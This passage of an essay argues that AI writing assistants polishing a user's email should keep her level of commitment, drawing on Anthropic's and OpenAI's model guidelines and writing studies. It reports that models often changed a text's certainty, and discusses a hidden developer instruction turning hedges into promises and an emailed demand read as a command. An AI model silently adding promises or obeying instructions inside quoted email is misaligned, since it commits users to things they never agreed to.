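- An unwanted promise is harder to withdraw than an unwanted hedge is to firm up.

Together, these points imply that a model in doubt should keep the user's level of commitment. Each point has exceptions, but in most of them the model should tell the user something rather than change her message without asking.

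### What the model knows about the sender

A model given only the sentence "I may be able to send the report by Friday" has less information about the sender's week than she does. This is less clear for an assistant connected to her calendar, files and inbox. Suppose her Thursday is free and the sales figures for the report arrived by email this morning. If she wrote the draft before opening that email, the assistant may have more information than she does about whether she can finish.

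The assistant still can't tell whether she wants to commit. She may have plans for Thursday that aren't in a shared calendar, or she may need her manager's approval. The assistant should therefore leave the decision to her. It should tell her that the figures have arrived and ask whether she wants to change "may be able to" to "will", which she can answer in one word.

People also misjudge their own work, often by underestimating how long it will take. A model with data on a hundred similar reports might predict the delivery date better than the sender can. But its prediction would more often justify warning her about a promise in her draft than adding one.

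A habitually modest sender who writes "may" but always delivers is a harder case. A model with access to her old emails could work out that she nearly always means yes. Her regular colleagues have received the same emails and can already read her "may" that way. A new client who hasn't seen them might take the word at face value, and the model could usefully point this out to her.

### Who has to keep the promise

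If the report doesn't arrive, the colleague will complain to the sender. Stanford HAI noted in 2020 that it is unclear who is responsible when an AI communication assistant makes an error, but that is mostly a question of how to divide the blame between the user and the software company. Even if the company is partly to blame because its model chose the wrong verb, the sender still has to write the report.

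The message also affects the colleague, who may cancel a backup because of what he reads. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes the people a model acts for from everyone else in a conversation. When Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

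On that view, the model doesn't have to get the colleague a firmer answer than the sender wants to give, but it shouldn't give him a false one. An accurate hedge serves both people, so it is unusually easy here to act for the sender while being fair to the colleague.

### What a request to polish authorizes

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so offering only one could be too literal. Making substantive edits to an essay's content would be too liberal if the user only asked for better flow, since they probably don't want radical changes. Adding a promise to an email is also a substantive edit.

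Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also consider the goal behind a request. Anthropic's example is a programmer who asks for one bug to be fixed. Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Similarly, a user who wants an email to her boss polished may well hope to impress him. Even if a firmer message seems to serve that goal, a model could tell her that her boss might prefer a definite date, and leave her to decide whether she can offer one.

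OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a more specific rule. A model that transforms a text, for example by translating, annotating or reformatting it, should change only what the user or developer asked it to change. In a chat, the model may tell the user that other changes are warranted. If a program will use the output directly, the model should follow the instructions without comment.

This rule supports keeping the user's level of commitment by default, but doesn't quite establish it. A translator knows to change the language and keep the meaning, whereas someone who says "polish this" asks for changes to the wording without saying which words matter. The substitution test for hedges identifies which words matter. The model can change the wording freely as long as this doesn't change what the recipient is entitled to expect.

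OpenAI lets context alone override its weakest defaults, which it calls guidelines. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. The rule on transforming text is one level higher, so a user or developer has to override it explicitly. If the rule covers polishing, "make this professional" wouldn't justify adding a promise, even if the model thinks professionals give firm dates.

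These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026. Its summary of the update in the *Model Release Notes* mentions some unspecified small changes but not the rule on transforming text. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, which fits the experiments in which GPT and Claude models often changed a text's certainty.

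A developer can also override the rule, for example by giving a writing tool a hidden instruction to turn every tentative statement into a commitment. Anthropic lets developers adjust Claude's behavior but not turn it against users' basic interests. A tool that secretly commits people to deadlines comes close to that limit, and a developer who wants firmer messages should at least tell users about the setting.

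### A firmer tone with the same commitment

Many users want to sound confident, and the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study generally welcomed it. A model can often make a message sound less nervous without making promises on the user's behalf, by removing apologies, repeated hedges and question marks after statements.

| Draft | Firmer tone | Firmer commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry, I'm not totally sure, but I might possibly be able to send the report on Friday? | I may be able to send the report on Friday. | I will send the report on Friday. |
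| I guess I could sort of take a look at the budget at some point, maybe? | I could look at the budget at some point. | I'll look at the budget. |
| I don't want to be difficult, but I'm kind of hoping to join the call, if I can get out of another meeting. | I hope to join the call if I can get out of another meeting. | I'll join the call. |

The wording in the middle column is calmer than in the drafts, but it gives the colleague no reason to expect more from the sender. Some users may still find "I may be able to" weak. A model can't make it much stronger without changing its meaning, so the user has to decide whether to commit to more.

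This also answers the objection that some hedges are only politeness. The default preserves the user's level of commitment, so a model can still trim a polite request. It needs more care with a tentative reply that may be a gentle refusal. Unless the user has said she means no, changing "I might be able to" to "I can't" is as much a guess as changing it to "I will".

A model can also add a commitment while leaving the original hedge alone. Suppose it returns "I may be able to send the report by Friday. I will confirm by Thursday." The first sentence is still at step 1 on the commitment scale, but the second is a new promise. If the sender is traveling on Thursday and forgets to confirm, she has broken that promise even if the report arrives on time.

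The extra sentence would help the colleague, who could wait until Thursday before paying for a backup. A model could reasonably suggest it in a note, such as "Do you know when you'll be able to confirm? You could add that." Even the softer "I should know by Thursday" needs the sender's approval, because the model has no information about when she'll know.

### Withdrawing a promise and firming up a hedge

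If the sender's message is too tentative, she can write again on Wednesday to confirm that her colleague will have the report by Friday, and he will probably be pleased. If the message commits her to too much, she has to ask him to release her from the promise, and he may already have made decisions that her second email can't undo, such as booking the client or canceling the analyst.

But for some messages, a firmer follow-up would come too late. If a client is choosing a designer this afternoon, a designer who writes "I may be able to deliver the artwork by Friday" could lose the job before she can confirm the date tomorrow. An applicant who writes "I might be able to start in June" could lose a job the same way if the employer has another good candidate.

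In these cases, an unnecessary hedge can be as hard to undo as a promise. But the user wrote the hedge herself and can change it before sending, while she may not notice a promise that the model added. The model can include a note to the designer that the client may want a firm date, and she can promise one if she knows she can meet it. If she can't, winning the job with a false promise may hurt her more than losing it.

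### Whether hedging makes people less credible

A more general worry is that people who constantly hedge seem less competent, so a model should help them break the habit. Erickson, Lind and colleagues (1978) found in *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting* that a witness was less credible when their speech included hedges, hesitations and other signs of uncertainty. The study tested these features together, so it doesn't show how much the hedges mattered.

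Hedges can also have the opposite effect. *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research* (Jensen, 2008) found that readers considered scientists and journalists more trustworthy when a news report hedged the findings. This may be because readers expect a careful scientist to mention a study's limits, whereas a hesitant witness may seem to be hiding something. Neither experiment tested messages about deadlines, where the recipient can later check whether the sender did what she wrote.

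The writers who seem least confident may gain the most from a model's help. Röttger and colleagues estimated that AI assistance made writers seem 18.3 points more confident on a 100-point scale when their own paragraphs had made them seem less confident than 90% of the others. Writers whose own paragraphs had made them seem more confident than 90% of the others gained only 2.6 points. Part of this gap may be chance, because a paragraph with an unusually low rating tends to be followed by one with a more typical rating. But the gap is large enough to suggest that hesitant writers would notice if a model stopped making them sound surer, though they would keep any gain that came from clearer prose.

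Sounding hesitant may also hurt some people more than others. Jeff Hancock, a communication researcher at Stanford, told Stanford HAI that an AI tool designed to sound authoritative would make everyone "sound like older white males". Its article gives the hypothetical example of a young Black woman who uses such a tool for a job application. The tool might help her overcome bias, but it would also limit her self-expression somewhat and reinforce the idea that the dominant group's style is the right one.

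She is entitled to make that trade, and a model should help if she asks. If it makes the change automatically, she doesn't get to choose. A model can also make her sound confident without inventing commitments. "I led the project and can discuss the results in an interview" sounds more assured than "I guess I kind of led the project", without committing her to anything she can't deliver.

### Readers and software that miss vague messages

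The wording of a message may also affect how software sorts and summarizes it in the recipient's inbox. Rodriguez Louro, in *The strangeness of writing e-mails for AI agents instead of human colleagues*, warns that such software tends to pick out an explicit date, task or responsible person, so it may rank a polite, indirect email low. For example, a direct question that names a document and a deadline can show up as a task, while a remark that it would be great to get "the ethics stuff sorted" may not.

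Rodriguez Louro, a linguist at the University of Western Australia, recommends using exact dates, naming the document and putting the main point first. She based her advice on her own informal tests of Microsoft 365 Copilot, so other software may behave differently. But the advice is sensible for human readers too, and little of it requires the writer to express more commitment. For example, "I may be able to send you the sales report by Friday, December 4" follows all three recommendations and still expresses only a possibility.

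The software could also create the opposite problem by summarizing that sentence as "Sales report: Friday, December 4". The sender can make this less likely by stating the uncertainty as plainly as the date, for example by writing "The date isn't confirmed yet." A model can suggest the extra sentence if the context shows that the recipient relies on summaries, but the sender often can't know whether the recipient does. Rodriguez Louro cites a 2026 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which four in ten Australian workers hadn't used AI at work.

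### When the user is too confident

A model that keeps the user's level of commitment by default will also keep promises the user shouldn't make. Suppose a user drafts "I will send the report by Friday" after telling the model that the sales figures won't arrive until the following Monday. If the model silently changes "will" to "may", it has taken a decision away from her. She might have a way to finish without the figures, or plan to leave them out.

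OpenAI gives a closely parallel example from computer code, in which a user asks a model to add type annotations to a function that should find the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug that makes it return zero for any list of positive numbers. In a chat, the model should add the annotations and tell the user about the bug without fixing it.

For the promised report, the model would return a polished message that still contains "I will" and add a separate note: "You said the figures arrive on Monday. Do you still want to promise the report by Friday?" The note should go to the sender and not into the email, because the colleague doesn't need to read about a doubt the sender may be able to resolve.

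Sometimes a model should raise a concern before drafting the message. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model that saving for a home and having a stable income are priorities, then later asks for a resignation letter because they want to quit tomorrow. In the preferred response, the model mentions these priorities before drafting the letter. That seems right for a decision that could cost someone months of income, but it would be tiresome for a message about an ordinary Friday deadline.

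Keeping the user's level of commitment by default doesn't oblige a model to write every message a user requests. If a user writes "There's no way I'll finish this, but tell the client he'll have it on Friday", keeping her wording would help her mislead the client with a promise she knows is false. The default only covers how a model should handle the commitment in a legitimate message.

### Interpreters and copyeditors

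Court interpreters have much less freedom than copyeditors to improve other people's words. The US federal courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* require a complete and accurate interpretation, without changes, omissions or additions. If a witness says in Spanish "I think the car was blue", the interpreter can't say "The car was blue" in English, even if the hedge sounds like a nervous habit, because the jury has to decide how much weight to give it.

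A copyeditor is supposed to improve the text. She can correct a spelling mistake without asking, but if a change might affect the meaning, she usually sends the author a query, such as "Do you mean that it will happen, or that it might?" The author can then answer before publication. An interpreter can't show the witness a draft, because the jury hears the words at once.

A model that polishes a message in a chat is in much the same position as a copyeditor. It can fix the grammar and ask before changing how committed the writer sounds. The comparison is imperfect because authors expect queries and usually answer them, whereas writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left most of the models' paragraphs unedited. A model that changes the level of commitment and relies on the writer to notice is doing its job badly, as a copyeditor would be.

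An agent that sends messages without showing them to the user is in the interpreter's position, because the user can't correct a message before the recipient sees it. Such an agent has less freedom to change the user's level of commitment than a chatbot does, even if it is more capable.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user drafts "Sorry, but I think I might be able to send the report by Friday, hopefully" and asks a model to make it more confident. She may want to change only how she comes across. A model trained on examples like those in Google's "Unhedge" prompt would probably write "I will send the report by Friday." It would be better to write "I may be able to send the report by Friday" and add a note to the user: "If you're sure you can deliver, you could write 'I will send the report by Friday', which the recipient will take as a promise."

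That gives her the firmer version without assuming she can commit to it. If her request was "Make this more confident, I've just finished the report", the model should write "I will send the report by Friday", because she has resolved the doubt. It can also be bolder with opinions, for example by changing "I think the second design is probably better" to "The second design is better". The user can adopt the firmer opinion just by agreeing with it.

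**"Shorten this."** The draft is "Thanks for checking in about the report. I've made a good start on it, and if the sales figures arrive by Wednesday as they're supposed to, I may be able to get it to you by Friday." The model can cut the thanks, the progress update and the remark about when the figures are due:

> If the sales figures arrive by Wednesday, I may be able to send the report by Friday.

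This reduces 37 words to 17. If the user wants something shorter, "Report possible by Friday if sales figures arrive by Wednesday" has 10. A very tight limit might force the model to drop the condition, but it can still keep the uncertainty, because "Maybe Friday" is shorter than "I will send it on Friday". The need for brevity is therefore almost never a good reason to turn a tentative message into a promise.

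A draft can hedge in one sentence and promise in another. Suppose the user writes to a colleague, "I may be able to send the report by Friday. Don't worry about the client meeting, you'll have everything you need." If the colleague needs the report for the meeting, the user has promised in the second sentence what the first leaves open. A model rewriting for consistency might change "may be able to" to "will", or weaken the reassurance.

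Either change could be wrong. If the sender has a backup in mind, the best version is "I may be able to send the report by Friday. If I can't, I'll send last month's figures for the meeting." But she may have written the reassurance out of habit, without thinking about what she was promising. The model should keep both sentences, correct any mistakes and ask which she meant. It shouldn't write the version with last month's figures unless she confirms that they exist and would be good enough.

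A colleague emails a user, "Can I count on the report by Friday? Yes or no, please." She pastes his email into the chat with her draft reply, "I may be able to", and asks the model to improve it. His demand doesn't authorize the model to change her answer to yes. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to treat instructions in quoted text or a shared email as information, not as commands.

It is useful information, because a vague reply will annoy him. His question is whether he can count on the report, and her draft has already answered that:

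> No, please don't count on it by Friday. I may still be able to send it by then.

This is clearer than the draft and still commits her only to a possibility. A bare "No" might make him think the report definitely won't arrive, which she hasn't said either. The new wording is blunter than hers, so the model should point out the opening "No" in case she would rather start with "I can't promise it".

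A user has an agent handle her inbox and send replies without her review while she's on a train, and the colleague's request for the report arrives. She hasn't written a draft, so the agent has no commitment to preserve and has to work from what she has authorized.

OpenAI wants a model and its user to agree in advance on what the model may do alone. It counts sending an email as a side effect that the model should control carefully. For example, an agent might be allowed to accept meetings but not deadlines. It could then reply to the colleague at step 0, "I see that you need the report by Friday", and put the request at the top of the user's list. It could not reply "I'll get back to you tonight", because that would commit the user to a deadline.

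If the user dictates "Tell him I may be able to send it by Friday", the agent's message should keep exactly that level of commitment. The agent can't send a promise and tell the user afterward, because the colleague may act on it before she can correct it.

The agent also shouldn't ask about everything. OpenAI warns that too many confirmations for trivial actions could lead users to approve them automatically. It makes sense for the agent to send routine acknowledgments without asking, but to ask before sending anything that commits the user to new work. The user could also give it more freedom, for instance by letting it accept any deadline at least two weeks away. She would then have authorized any promise within that limit, even if she never saw the sentence.

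### Three possible rules

A developer who accepts the argument so far still has to decide what a model should do when it isn't sure what the user wants. There are at least three options:

| Rule | What the model does when asked to polish a message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always preserve | It keeps the commitment and makes no comment. | The user gets no warning about a promise she may not be able to keep. |
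| Preserve and flag | It keeps the commitment and tells the user if she may want to change it. | Too many notes teach her to ignore them. |
| Infer from context | It chooses the commitment it thinks she wants. | It will sometimes make promises that she didn't want. |

Taken literally, "always preserve" is too strict, because it would stop a model from following "Turn this into a promise", and the user has every right to make a promise. As a default for when the user makes no such request, the rule is easy to test. A tester with a set of matched drafts can check whether each message keeps the same level of commitment, without guessing what an imaginary user wanted.

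A model that guesses whether users want to make a firmer commitment can be right about most of them and still add many unwanted promises. Suppose 100 users ask a model to polish tentative messages, and 10 of them would be happy to make a promise. If the model guesses correctly for 90% of those 10 users and 90% of the other 90, it adds 9 promises that users wanted and 9 that they didn't, so half of the promises it adds are mistakes. It also leaves one message more tentative than the user would have liked.

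If the model kept the user's level of commitment in all 100 messages, it would leave 10 of them too tentative. Inferring the level the user wants also gets 10 messages wrong, but 9 of those errors are unwanted promises, and keeping the original level produces none. Even if inference were 99% accurate, about one in 12 of the promises it inferred would be unwanted.

The result depends on how many users want to promise. If 50 of the 100 did, a model that inferred their intent with 90% accuracy would make 5 unwanted promises and leave 5 messages too tentative, while a model that kept each user's level of commitment would leave 50 too tentative. Nobody seems to have measured this share for everyday messages, and it probably differs between salespeople and lawyers. A company could ask its own users what they want.

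If the model flags the tentative wording it kept, users who wanted a firmer commitment can fix it more easily. The 10 users who wanted to promise would see a note such as "I kept 'may be able to'. Change it to 'will' if you're sure", and could fix the message in a second. The other 90 would have to read a note they didn't need, so the model could add one only when it has a specific reason, such as a recipient who has asked for a firm answer or a draft that contradicts itself.

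OpenAI's general advice on clarifying questions also supports keeping the user's level of commitment by default. Under that advice, a model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and can often state an assumption for the user to correct. A model can safely assume that the user wants to keep "may be able to" because the user wrote it.

Anthropic generally prefers to give its models good judgment instead of strict rules, because rules often fail in situations nobody anticipated. It makes an exception where mistakes would be so serious that predictability becomes critical. A late report isn't that serious. But preserving commitment also takes judgment, because a model has to work out whether "could" is polite, whether "I hope to" is a refusal and whether "confident" means a promise. A sensible default covers the cases where the model has tried to work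 this out and still can't tell.

For a chat, preserving and flagging is the best of the three options. A tool that inserts its output straight into an email has nowhere to put a note, so there the model should preserve the commitment silently. The model should use inference to decide what the draft means and when to add a note, but not to make a promise on the user's behalf. Belem and colleagues' results suggest that writing the rule into a prompt won't be enough, so a developer who adopts the default would also need to check whether the model follows it.
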